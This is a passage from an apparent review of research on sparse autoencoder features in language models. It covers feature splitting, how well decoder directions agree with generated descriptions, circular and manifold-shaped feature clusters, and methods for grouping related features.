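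On this account, many clusters of similar directions form because the dictionary has too little room for separate features. "Pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat" are close together because both contain "pet", and the similarity should disappear once "pet" has its own feature. The fall in the median cosine between word-beginning features, mentioned earlier, fits this prediction. Even then, the hierarchy can still appear in which features fire together. In the largest dictionary for one of the models, the researchers used co-activation to find 114,762 parent-child pairs, with chains such as music, jazz and John Coltrane.

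Much of the disagreement may be due to differences in how many features can fire at once. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, the average number of active features stayed between 35 and 44 while dictionary size grew from 768 to 98,304. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* raised the number from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. When the smaller dictionaries also had 128 active features, the "a" feature no longer disappeared at middle sizes. Too tight a limit on active features may therefore cause more of the splitting than dictionary size does. However, in the first-letter experiments on Gemma, letting more features fire made the letter features less precise.

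The new results do not settle the question. The directions that persist from the 4,096-feature dictionary could match at most about 2% of the features in the largest dictionary, and there is no larger dictionary in which to test the rest. The account of molecules treats features from the largest dictionary as the atoms, so it cannot show that they are indivisible. The tests also used only embedding models, not the internal activations of a language model.

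Even if atoms exist, their directions need not be unique. The theorem for hierarchies guarantees only that an SAE identifies which inputs make a parent and its child fire. If some multiple of the parent's direction is subtracted from the child's, the parent can fire more strongly to compensate, and both features still fire on the same inputs. The cosine between two perpendicular atoms could then become anything from 0 to almost −1. In such a case, clustering by direction would have no single right answer, although the hierarchy based on when the features fire would still have one.

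Another approach, used in *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026), is to train a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalise the main SAE for directions that the meta-SAE can rebuild. The gains in GPT-2 large were modest. The average absolute phi between features was 7.5% lower than in the same SAE without the penalty, and scores on the fuzzing test of descriptions were 7.6% higher. Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss slightly more with the penalty (3.1%) than without it (2.5%). The penalty should also weaken clusters of similar directions, even though GPT-2 itself has not changed.

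Researchers could test this dispute directly by training SAEs of increasing size on layer 8 of GPT-2, letting the number of active features grow with the dictionary, and then training a meta-SAE on each one. If the features in larger dictionaries are closer to atomic, the share of variance that the shared parts explain should fall well below 55%.

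## Whether similar directions have similar descriptions

Several of the studies discussed so far grouped features by direction and then used the features' descriptions to check whether the groups made sense. This check works only if features with similar directions tend to have similar descriptions. They do on average, but not consistently enough to use clusters based on direction and clusters based on descriptions interchangeably.

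### A positive correlation in 130 of 136 dictionaries

Zhang and Wang directly tested whether similar directions have similar descriptions, using 95,206 pairs of features from 136 SAEs. The SAEs cover seven designs and several small language models, from a one-layer model trained on simple stories to Gemma 2 2B.

A language model wrote the descriptions from short passages, cut to eight tokens around the point where the feature fired most strongly. Zhang and Wang don't say which model they used for this test, but in their main experiments it was Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, limited to 15 words per description. For every pair, they compared the decoder cosine with the description similarity, which they computed with sentence-BERT.

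They measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The median across the 136 SAEs was about 0.43, and 130 of them had a positive correlation. Longer passages of up to 64 tokens gave the same trend.

The test used about 700 pairs per SAE, out of more than eight million in even the smallest dictionaries. Zhang and Wang write only that the pairs had "sufficiently distinct decoder directions", without giving a threshold, so it is unclear which pairs were used. The choice matters because most pairs in a dictionary have cosines near zero, and a sample with many closely aligned pairs will usually give a higher correlation than a random sample from the same SAE.

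The SAEs also seem to differ from one another. With 700 pairs, chance moves a correlation by only about 0.04, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why six SAEs had no positive correlation. But the pooled correlation was positive and significant for every language model and every SAE design.

### Why most close neighbours still differ

A correlation of 0.43 describes the whole range of pairs, but a cluster depends on the closest pairs. Suppose similarity of direction and similarity of description follow a joint normal distribution with this correlation. If we draw two pairs of features at random, the pair with the more similar directions will also have the more similar descriptions about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

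Under the same assumption, if a dictionary has 16,384 features, only about one in thirty of a feature's ten nearest neighbours by direction would also be among its ten nearest by description. That is roughly fifty times the chance rate, but the two lists would still barely overlap. The overlap is probably greater for near-duplicates in real dictionaries, which a bell curve doesn't allow for.

In Zhang and Wang's plot, the average description similarity rises steadily with decoder cosine. Such a plot can look convincing even if the individual pairs are widely scattered, because each point averages over many of them.

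Some of the scatter comes from noise in the descriptions. Suppose we described every feature twice, from separate passages, and the two sets of description similarities had a correlation of $R$ with each other. Then, approximately,

$$r_{\text{measured}}=r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R}.$$

If $R$ were 0.5, a measured correlation of 0.43 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.61. Measuring $R$ would require only a second round of descriptions and would show how much of the disagreement better descriptions could remove.

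### Distant features with similar descriptions

*SAEExplainer* examines the pairs of features with the lowest decoder cosines. It uses 2,000 features from layer 15 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which form about two million pairs. Its Feature Semantic Similarity Rate is the share of pairs in the lowest tenth by decoder cosine that are also in the top tenth by description similarity. Because the rate measures relative similarity, a pair can count even if its two descriptions have clearly different wording.

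The researchers compared three sets of descriptions. Two came from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, where GPT-4o mini writes the default descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 can write alternatives. The third came from their own describing model. The text embedder Qwen3-Embedding-4B turned all the descriptions into vectors.

| Describing model | Similarity rate for distant pairs | Average description cosine of distant pairs | Sentences that activated the feature |
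|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.92% | 0.475 | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.66% | 0.406 | 55.7% |
| SAEExplainer | 3.74% | 0.383 | 58.4% |

The last column comes from a separate test on 300 features from the same layer. A language model wrote ten sentences to fit each description, and a sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature at more than half its highest recorded strength.

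With the default descriptions, features with very different directions had similar descriptions more often than the 10% expected by chance. If the bell curve with a correlation of 0.43 held over the whole range, the rate would be only about 1%, and all three sets are well above that.

One reason may be that pairs labeled "distant" can still share a subject. Most cosines are near zero, so the lowest tenth is mostly negative, which means the features point partly in opposite directions. For example, a feature for rising prices and one for falling prices might have a negative cosine but deserve similar descriptions. Ranking the pairs by how close their cosines are to zero would avoid this problem.

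However, opposite meanings can't explain the difference between the first two rows, because both use the same features and text embedder. Changing only the describing model cut the rate by more than half. This is good evidence that GPT-4o mini's descriptions made many features look more alike than they are.

The third row is harder to interpret. SAEExplainer adds the feature's decoder direction to the describing model's own activations, and the model writes a description from that, without seeing any passages. Similar directions are almost the same input, so they will tend to produce similar descriptions, and this alone could lower the rate. The last column is fairer because it tests the descriptions against the feature's firing.

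A low rate does not show that the descriptions are accurate, either. Randomly shuffling the descriptions among the features would give a rate of about 10%, which is lower than GPT-4o mini's.

### What a cluster of descriptions contains

Clustering by description groups features whose descriptions have similar wording. This can happen for several reasons that have little to do with the network.

Vague language is one reason features with different directions can have similar descriptions. In Llama 3.1 8B, one feature fires on code for styling web pages and another on code for setting up databases. Their directions are far apart, but Neuronpedia's descriptions of both begin with "Technical terms related to", followed by web development for the first and databases for the second. Descriptions this broad could fit many features, and the shared opening makes these two look even more similar.

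Features with similar directions can also have different descriptions. For example, two features with close directions fire on "has" and on forms of "have". Neuronpedia describes the first as possession or ownership and the second as instances of the word "have". Because one description names a meaning and the other names a word, clustering by description might separate two features that belong together.

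Some descriptions are wrong. One Llama feature fires on film titles that contain the word "Hates". GPT-5 described it as responding to third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". "Hates" is such a verb, but a sentence written to fit that description didn't activate the feature at all. When the passages that activate a feature have several things in common, the describing model can pick the wrong one. Clustering by description would put this feature among features for grammar.

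A feature may also fire on two unrelated things when its description covers only one. Zhang and Wang imagine a rare feature that fires on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles, with a description that covers only Socrates. Testing the description on randomly drawn passages will seldom reveal the gap, just as it fails to reveal that the "stop" feature's description is too broad. The feature would then join a cluster of philosophers.

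A test can miss errors in a description even when its sample is balanced. Zhang and Wang built 80 artificial features and gave each a correct description and a false one that swapped the feature's strong and medium triggers. Their ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80. Tests that only check whether a feature fires scored it higher for at most 22, because both descriptions predict firing on the same inputs.

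The text embedder adds its own pattern. In the table above, descriptions of distant features have an average cosine of 0.38 to 0.48, so a value of 0.4 is no sign of a relationship. One way to get such values is for every embedding to contain a large common component. If embeddings of length one share a component $c$ and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine is

$$\cos(e_j,e_k)=\|c\|^2,$$

and a cosine of 0.38 means that 38% of each embedding's squared length is the same for all descriptions. The component could come from stock phrases, from the embedder, or from both. Subtracting the average embedding would remove it.

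Clustering with a fixed threshold is very sensitive to the common component, because raising every cosine by the same amount can push more pairs over the threshold even though their ranking stays the same. A threshold that works for one embedding model may therefore group unrelated features when used with another. Zhang and Wang used sentence-BERT and SAEExplainer used Qwen, so their raw similarities are not comparable. Embedding one set of descriptions with both models and clustering each set of embeddings would show how many groups depend on the model.

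### How much context a feature uses

Direction can also carry information that a short description leaves out. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measured how much of the preceding text influences a feature. For each token $t$, they calculated how strongly the feature's firing strength $h$ reacts to a small change in that token's embedding $x_t$. They turned these influences into shares and computed their entropy:

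$$p_t=\frac{\|\partial h/\partial x_t\|^2}{\sum_s\|\partial h/\partial x_s\|^2},\qquad H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

This entropy, called nonlocality, is 0 if only one token matters and 7 if 128 tokens matter equally. It should be low for a feature that represents one particular word and high for a feature that represents the topic of a passage.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Lin and colleagues chose six features with different nonlocality and found the ten nearest neighbours of each by decoder cosine similarity. The neighbours tended to have nonlocality in a similar range. Six features is a small sample, but the measure is fairly stable. At this layer, the ranking of 2,000 features by nonlocality on Wikipedia text correlated at 0.82 with their ranking on mathematics problems.

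Features with similar descriptions do not necessarily have similar nonlocality. A feature that fires on the word "therefore" and one that tracks a whole argument could both be described as "logical reasoning", but the first depends on a single token and the second on many. Descriptions do carry some information about nonlocality, since Lin and colleagues also found that features with more abstract descriptions tend to have higher nonlocality.

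Descriptions can mislead people who choose features by what they seem to mean. Lin and colleagues examined features that other researchers had used to block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Most of the effective features had low nonlocality and responded to position in the prompt rather than to harmful intent. A model given only harmful prompts could easily describe such a feature as detecting harm, which would put the feature in the wrong cluster.

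### The wedding features that directions missed

Directions and descriptions can both miss features that have similar effects on what the model writes. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured these effects by adding a feature's decoder direction to the activations while the model generated text. They then ran the generated text through the unchanged model and recorded how strongly every SAE feature fired. The effect of a feature is the list of differences

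$$y=\mathbb E_{\text{steered}}[h]-\mathbb E_{\text{unsteered}}[h],$$

where $h$ contains the firing strengths of all features in the dictionary. The causal similarity defined earlier compares immediate changes in the scores for the next token, whereas this method compares the passages that result. It takes much more compute. With 896 continuations of 32 tokens per feature, a dictionary of 16,384 features needs about 470 million generated tokens.

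In an early experiment on the first version of Gemma 2B, researchers started from a wedding feature and looked for related ones. They went through the features with similar effects, added those that seemed to fit, and repeated the search from each new feature. Then they did the same with decoder directions.

| Found by direction only | Found by both | Found by effect only |
|---|---|---|
| Parents, siblings | Wedding, marriage, wife, husband, relationship | Wedding invitation, bride and groom, ceremony, familial relationships, photography, venue, party, marriage act, romantic, in-laws, newly-wed |

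Looking for features with similar effects found 16 of the 18, while looking for features with similar directions found only seven. The additional features make sense because a photography feature and a ceremony feature can both lead the model to write about weddings, even if their directions are not similar.

This is only one group, though, and the researchers decided by hand which features belonged. They searched by effect first, which may have shaped their idea of what a wedding feature is. They also don't report how many candidates they rejected, which matters because a method that returns 100 candidates with 16 good ones may be less useful than one that returns ten with seven good ones.

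Effect vectors have a common component too. One example in the study is a feature of Gemma 2 2B that fires on months after a day, as in "1st of January". Adding its direction made the model write the digits of years, but the largest change was in an unrelated feature that fires on 45% of tokens. That change makes up about 72% of the squared length of the ten largest changes listed. The same unrelated feature also changed the most when a quite different direction was added. Clustering raw effect vectors by cosine could therefore group features just because they disturb the model in this general way. Subtracting the average effect first would help.

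The month feature also shows that different measures can put the same feature in different clusters. A description written from the passages where it fires would group it with other month features, while its effects on what the model writes group it with features for years and digits. Neither grouping is wrong, because they are based on different properties of the feature.

*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* measured another kind of effect, in which a feature in one part of a layer changes a feature in the layer's output. In Pythia-160M, the researchers tested 262,735 combinations of an existing feature, an update feature written by the layer, and a target feature. Removing the update feature strongly changed the target in 38,125 of them. In 88.0% of these, neither the existing feature nor the update feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with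 the target.

When the update feature and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, removing the update had a strong effect 70.2% of the time, compared with 14.5% overall. A high cosine is therefore good evidence of a connection, although a low cosine is only weak evidence that there isn't one. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, this threshold missed a smaller share of the strong effects, 53.6%. These results measure influence, and a feature can influence another without having a related meaning.

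### When a language model picks the related features

Another option is to ask a language model which features belong together instead of computing distances. Cao and colleagues compared this with their own distance, which is small if two features fire most strongly on tokens with similar activations.

One test used diagrams of 50 features, each diagram traced from a model's computation on one task. The features in each diagram were divided into five groups. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote a caption for half the features in a group, then had to use the caption to pick the other half out of a mixture that included features from other groups.

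| Method of grouping | Accuracy, Gemma 2 2B | Accuracy, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' distance | 0.605 | 0.688 |
| Choice by gpt-oss-120b | 0.582 | 0.654 |
| Cosine between decoder directions | 0.519 | 0.690 |

The margins of error are about 0.014 for Gemma and 0.02 for GPT-2. The language model's choices therefore beat decoder cosine in Gemma but not in GPT-2.

This reversal may arise because the two models' SAEs were trained on different kinds of activation. The diagrams contain features from many layers. The GPT-2 SAEs were trained on the running activation that each layer passes to the next, so directions from different layers remain roughly comparable. The Gemma SAEs were trained on what one component of each layer adds, which may differ much more between layers. The Gemma result is therefore weak evidence about decoder cosines within a single dictionary.

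Asking a language model also doesn't scale well. With 200-feature diagrams, the task no longer fit in the model's context window, so the researchers could not test it.

### One model as describer, namer and judge

In that experiment, gpt-oss-120b chose the groups for one of the methods, wrote the captions for all the methods, and judged the results. Using the same model for these steps can make a cluster look coherent even if the network does not treat its members alike.

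Suppose a language model describes 20 unrelated features as "technical terms" of some kind. A text embedder places the descriptions close together, and a clustering algorithm groups them. The language model reads the 20 descriptions, names the group "technical vocabulary", and, when asked, judges that the members fit the name. Every step after the first uses only text from earlier steps, so none of them can correct the original mistake.

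Cao and colleagues matched 100 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B to features from layer 13. For each match, gpt-oss-120b described both features from the tokens on which they fired, then judged whether the two descriptions it had written were similar. It judged them similar for 58.6% of the matches made with the researchers' distance measure, but for only 20.4% of those made with decoder cosine.

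The researchers compute distance from the tokens on which a feature fires most strongly, and the descriptions also come from tokens on which the feature fires. This overlap may lead the judge to favour their method over decoder cosine, which uses no tokens.

In a second test, which did not use a language model as a judge, Cao and colleagues replaced each feature with its match and measured Gemma's prediction loss, where lower is better. The loss was practically the same with their distance (2.74784) as with decoder cosine (2.74774), so the large advantage found with the judge did not appear in the model's predictions. This doesn't prove that the judge's result was wrong, because replacing so few features may barely affect the loss whatever the matches are.

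### Bringing the network back into the test

The most direct way to avoid this circularity is to test a cluster's name on new activations. In their ranking test for single features, Zhang and Wang wrote each description from the 20 passages that activated the feature most strongly and left those passages out of the test.

The same approach works for clusters. A model names a cluster from some of its members and passages, then predicts which new passages will activate the members it has not seen. The test must show the model passages rather than descriptions of the unseen members. If the clusters were formed from descriptions, those members will share the same stock phrases, and the model could recognise them by wording alone.

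The families of scientific features in O'Neill and colleagues' work partly met this standard, because a model had to use a family's summary to predict which abstracts would activate the family. A cluster named only from its descriptions has not passed any such test.

Researchers can also have a language model write new sentences that fit a cluster's name, then check whether the cluster's features fire on them. *SAEExplainer* does this for single features. For example, describing the "Hates" feature as verbs ending in "-s" sounds plausible but fails this test. For a cluster, each member should fire on some of the new sentences, and features from neighbouring clusters should fire less often.

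Using a different judge also helps, but agreement between language models is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about the network, because the models learn from much the same text and may share assumptions about which concepts belong together. Zhang and Wang tested all four pairings of two describing models and two judges on six SAEs. Their main finding, that the features with the largest share of activation have less accurate descriptions, held up on average, so it does not depend on one particular model.

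People can also judge the matches, provided they don't know which method produced each one. Cao and colleagues ran a blind test of this kind on features for adding two digits. They ran the model on all 100 sums of two numbers from 0 to 9 and drew each feature's firing as a grid, where a feature for "the first number is 5" appears as a single row. Volunteers then ranked candidate matches for 100 features and clearly preferred the matches chosen by Cao and colleagues' distance measure.

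Unlike most of the other tests, this one has an objective answer. It also shows that descriptions can miss differences between features, since all of these could reasonably be described as "addition" although their grids differ. The volunteers' preference supports using the researchers' distance for fine distinctions like these, but arithmetic features are unusually easy to draw and may not be representative of a whole dictionary.

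Researchers can also check features without using descriptions. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns Gemma's final activations into scores for the next token. This gives the tokens that the feature promotes most directly. A feature passed if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and its influence was concentrated on few tokens.

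The researchers compared the results with the judgments of Llama 3 70B, which was not shown how the test had classified each feature. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also removed features that had passed and compared them with features that had failed but fired in the same place. In 88% to 100% of the pairs, removing the feature that had passed changed the score of its top token more.

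If features are clustered by their descriptions, one could check whether those in a cluster promote related tokens more often than random features do. This would be a useful independent test because it doesn't rely on text written by a language model. It would be less independent for features clustered by decoder direction, because features with similar directions usually promote similar tokens.

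The check also covers only part of a dictionary. On average, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B passed, and that share depends on thresholds the researchers set by hand. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none passed in the first layers, but over half did in the last. Liu and Deng could instead identify many of the early features by the input tokens that activate them, which they found from the encoder weights. If a feature passes neither test, checking whether it belongs in a cluster requires running the network on new text, or removing the feature and measuring what changes.

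## Clusters that represent one continuous variable

The tests described so far treat each feature as a separate concept and check whether it belongs with its neighbours. In some clusters, however, the features may be ranges of one continuous variable. Suppose an SAE has one feature for freezing weather, one for mild weather and one for heat. Their descriptions look like those of a feature family, but the network may have a single variable, temperature, which the SAE has split into three.

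### Seven days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give the best-known example in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They took about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small and used spectral clustering to sort their decoder directions into 1,000 groups. For Mistral 7B, a larger model, they used an SAE with 65,536 features. Spectral clustering was hard to run on that many, so they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, dropped links below 0.5, and counted each connected set of features as a cluster. This gave about 2,700.

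To see what a cluster $S$ represents, they ran the SAE on text and added up only the contributions of that cluster's features:

$$r(x)=\sum_{i\in S}h_i(x)\,d_i$$

Every token on which at least one member fires gives one point $r(x)$, and projecting these points onto their principal components shows their shape. In one GPT-2 cluster, the points for the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order. In two other clusters, the points for the months and for the years of the twentieth century also lay around circles in order. The method also found clusters for the days and the months in Mistral.

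The order is strong evidence that the seven or twelve concepts are related. If direction doesn't matter, seven points can go around a circle in 360 orders and twelve points in about 20 million, and only one order in each case matches the calendar. Apollo Research cited the circle as evidence that the positions of features carry information that a list of seven descriptions would leave out.

### Why an SAE cuts a circle into pieces

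A circle lies in a plane, so two perpendicular directions are enough to describe it. But SAE features cannot have negative activations, so two features can represent only the part of the plane between their directions. SAEs are also trained to use few features at a time. An SAE with enough features can therefore do better by placing many of them around the circle and using only the nearest ones for each point.

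Engels and colleagues confirmed this with small SAEs trained on points from a perfect circle. With only two features, the SAE had to use both on every point and shift the result with its bias. With ten, the features spread out around the circle and only some fired on each point. Any set of directions would have worked equally well if rotated, so the choice of individual features to represent the circle was arbitrary.

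The choice of clustering algorithm matters for such a shape. If $n$ features are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine of $\cos(2\pi/n)$. With seven features, the cosine is 0.62 for neighbours, −0.22 for features two steps apart and −0.90 for those three steps apart. Most pairs therefore have negative cosines, but linking every pair with a cosine above 0.5 still joins all seven features into one chain. Chaining is usually a weakness, but here it keeps the variable in one cluster, whereas k-means would tend to cut it into arcs.

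In practice, the cosines are higher than this because the features share a component. In the GPT-2 clusters, the circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first measured intensity, so the shape is closer to a cone. The Mistral cluster for days also depended on the threshold, since a low threshold merged all the features into a single cluster and a high one separated them all.

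### Can the circle be split into simpler parts?

Engels and colleagues call a shape reducible if some choice of axes splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, are roughly independent for places mentioned in text. A family of features for mutually exclusive concepts, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction, is reducible in the second way.

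For independence, they rotated the axes through 1,000 angles and recorded the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates. A low value means that the shape splits into independent parts. For exclusive parts, they looked for the thin band that contains the largest share of the points:

$$M_\epsilon=\max_{v,c}\;P\Big(|\langle v,r\rangle+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(\langle v,r\rangle+c)^2\big]}\Big),\qquad \epsilon=0.1$$

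If each of seven equally common days had its own perpendicular direction, the other six days would all be at zero along the Monday direction, so one narrow band would contain 86% of the points. If the days are instead the corners of a regular heptagon, a narrow band can contain at most two of them, or 29% of the points.

Ranking the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by a combination of the two scores puts the days 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. A different combination of the scores puts the months 105th. The scores therefore help narrow a search but don't identify circles by themselves. Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 500 GPT-2 clusters and 2,000 Mistral clusters by eye and found few other clear cases. They don't know whether such shapes are rare or their method misses them.

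The researchers also computed the scores on two-dimensional projections of each cluster, which can hide the fact that a cluster consists of mutually exclusive parts. For example, seven perpendicular vectors of equal length can form a perfect heptagon when projected onto the right plane. This is unlikely for the days of the week because they appear in calendar order, but a cluster with no known order can't be checked this way.

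### Does the model use the circle?

To test whether models calculate with these circles, the researchers asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months, while Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about as many as it would get right by guessing. GPT-2 has the circles but apparently cannot use them for this task, so finding a shape in a cluster does not show that the model calculates with it.

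In Mistral and Llama, researchers fitted a circle to the activations on the day's token, using the top five principal components. They then moved an activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the model's answer towards the answer for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. The position on the circle is therefore enough for the later layers to identify which day the question is about.

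That experiment used a circle fitted to labelled days, so it did not test the cluster. A second experiment tested it by using the plane that clustering had found in layer 8 of Mistral. The researchers subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's, so lower is better. The difference averaged −2.01 with the cluster's plane and −2.58 with the plane fitted directly. When they used each plane in layer 6, only the cluster's plane still worked (−2.32, compared with 0.03 for the directly fitted one). This is much better evidence that a group of features works as a unit than the experiments on emotion clusters or on PaCE's word clusters, although the researchers still needed labels to place the days within the plane.

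If a circle of seven days represents a continuous variable rather than seven separate values, the positions between the days should also be meaningful. In Mistral, the cluster for days has points for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and the cluster for months has points for "winter" between December and January. Engels and colleagues also found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation towards Tuesday, while "very early" shifts it towards Sunday.

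The last result comes from layer 30 of 32. In the arithmetic task, Mistral copies the day from the day's token to the end of the prompt at around layers 15 to 17, and changing the circle at the day's token has little effect after that. The circle does have positions between days, but these experiments do not show that the model uses them.

### Features as tiles

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the idea to many more variables. They use "manifold" to mean a curve or curved surface of few dimensions inside the activation space. They filled template sentences with different values of variables such as temperature, age, year and colour, and recorded the activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for each variable formed a smooth shape, such as a line for temperature and a curved surface for colour.

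They describe three ways in which an SAE can represent such a shape:

- In capture, a small fixed group of features serves as coordinate axes for the whole shape.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch, with little overlap.
- In dilution, the stretches overlap and several partly redundant features fire at each point.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. For example, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows a feature for cold weather that fires at one end of the temperature line and a feature for extreme heat that fires at the other.

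The researchers first tested the account on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. They built each artificial activation by adding points from four of the shapes. They then trained SAEs with 512 features, varying the limit on active features from 3 to 25. As the limit rose, the SAEs went from shattering to capture and then to dilution.

It is less clear how many active features capture works best with. In one result, capture peaked near four, but the cleanest groups appeared with 8 to 16. The shapes need between two and three dimensions on average, so capturing four shapes at once should take about ten active features, which fits the second result better.

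They then trained SAEs of five designs on Llama, and none captured the variables compactly. For each variable, they picked features one at a time, always taking the one that accounted for the most of what was still unexplained. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features passed the number of dimensions the shape needed. Individual features also responded to overlapping ranges of a variable, which is dilution.

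The years are a less clear example of tiling. Many features fired on one year in every ten, and others indicated the decade. The researchers recorded activations on the last token of each year. Llama 3.1 splits numbers into tokens of up to three digits, so the last token of "1987" is "7", and a feature that fires on every tenth year may be responding to that digit rather than to a position in time.

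### Grouping features that avoid each other

Tiles create a problem for clustering. Two tiles on different parts of a curve may have dissimilar directions and never fire together, so neither decoder cosine nor ordinary co-activation would group them. Bhalla and colleagues instead use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ fires and −1 if it doesn't. The model assigns each combination of firings the probability

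$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

Here $h_i$ is a fitted constant that accounts for how often feature $i$ fires. It is different from the firing strength $h_i(x)$ used so far. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two features fire together more often than the rest of the model explains, and negative if they fire together less often. Within a group, capture should produce positive couplings, shattering should produce negative ones, and dilution should produce a mixture. The researchers therefore cluster by the size of $J_{ij}$ and ignore its sign.

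One study compared five similarity measures on three features each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and the conditional probability that features fire together separated the three groups most clearly, while cosine similarity between decoder vectors failed to separate them. This failure seems to contradict Engels and colleagues, who found the group of day features using cosine similarity.

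The test is small, with nine pairs of features that belong together. The choice of features may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If the researchers picked them with the same step-by-step procedure as before, each new feature had to explain what the earlier ones had missed, which favours features that point in different directions. For example, three features spread evenly around a circle have cosines of −0.5 with one another. In a full dictionary, other features might fill the gaps between them and link them into a chain.

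A negative coupling between two features doesn't show that they represent one continuous variable, because features can rarely fire together for many other reasons. Features for French and German text, for example, will seldom fire together, although no continuous variable connects them. Negative couplings are also hard to estimate for rare features. In one of the Llama SAEs, 64 of 32,768 features fire on an average token, so two typical features would fire together by chance only about four times in a million tokens. It therefore takes a lot of text to tell whether two features fire together less often than chance would predict.

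When Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to that SAE, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group they had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. They check each group for low-dimensional structure before accepting it, which should remove some groups whose features have in common only that they rarely activate together.

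They also argue for analysing groups on grounds that don't depend on the Ising model. If each feature covers one piece of a curve, the curve can be divided in many equally good ways, which would explain why separate SAEs learn different features. Adding one feature's direction would push the activation off the curve, which would explain why steering with single features often works badly. Even an accurate description of one feature would miss the variable. In support, they found that features from different SAEs matched poorly by direction, but that the SAEs represented the points of a given variable in very similar ways. They still call grouping features after training a workaround, and would prefer methods that learn whole shapes from the start.

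### Looking for mixtures in Gemma 2 9B

A cluster could also represent a mixture of a few states. Suppose a model is unsure whether a passage is a news report, a diary or an advertisement. It could represent the three probabilities as a position in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty, and a point in the middle means that all three are equally likely. With corners $v_k$, the position is

$$x=\sum_k b_kv_k,\qquad b_k\ge 0,\qquad \sum_k b_k=1.$$

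The weights $b_k$ are called barycentric coordinates, and a shape built this way with any number of corners is called a simplex. Earlier studies found such shapes in small transformers trained on the output of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit symbols. A good predictor of these symbols has to track the probability of each state.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for similar shapes in a language model trained on ordinary text. The search used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features. It began with k-subspace clustering, which resembles k-means but gives each cluster a low-dimensional subspace instead of a centre. The algorithm repeats two steps:

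1. Assign each decoder direction $d_i$ to the cluster whose subspace preserves most of its length, which is the cluster $c$ with the largest $\|U_c^{\top}d_i\|$, where the columns of $U_c$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace.
2. Recompute each subspace from the main directions of its members.

Two perpendicular or even opposite directions can belong to the same cluster if they lie in the same plane. The method can therefore keep all parts of a circle or all corners of a triangle together, while clustering by cosine similarity may separate them.

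Levinson ran the clustering twice, with 512 and with 768 clusters, then used a small neural network called AANet to fit simplices with two to seven corners to each candidate cluster's contributions to the activation. Of the 1,280 clusters in the two runs, 13 passed the geometric screening. These "priority clusters" had 4 to 26 features each, and a triangle was the best fit for 11 of them.

For comparison, Levinson divided the features at random into groups with the same range of sizes and screened them the same way. Only three passed, and these became the null clusters. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 in favour of the real ones would be about 1%. This is fair evidence that the real clusters have more low-dimensional structure. However, features chosen because their directions share a subspace would be expected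 to have more of this structure whether or not they represent a mixture.

The method can find mixtures where they are known to exist. In a small transformer trained on five hidden processes at once, it recovered a separate cluster for each process. The clusters explained between 31% and 89% of the variance in the true probabilities, though these figures come from the best of many settings.

### Corners without a mixture

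A triangle can also appear when there is no mixture. If three features divide a subspace so that only one of them fires in each region, AANet can still fit the data well by placing a corner at each region. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact.

Levinson tested whether the barycentric coordinates predict the model's next token better than any single feature in the cluster. For each of the 50 tokens whose probability varied most, Levinson fitted a linear model that predicts the token's log-probability from the coordinates, then compared it with the best of the linear models fitted to each feature alone. The test used two sets of examples, one near the corners of the simplex and one from its interior.

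| Cluster | Features | Tokens better predicted by coordinates, near corners | Tokens better predicted by coordinates, interior | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | Both |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | Both |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | Interior |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | Interior |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | Near corners |
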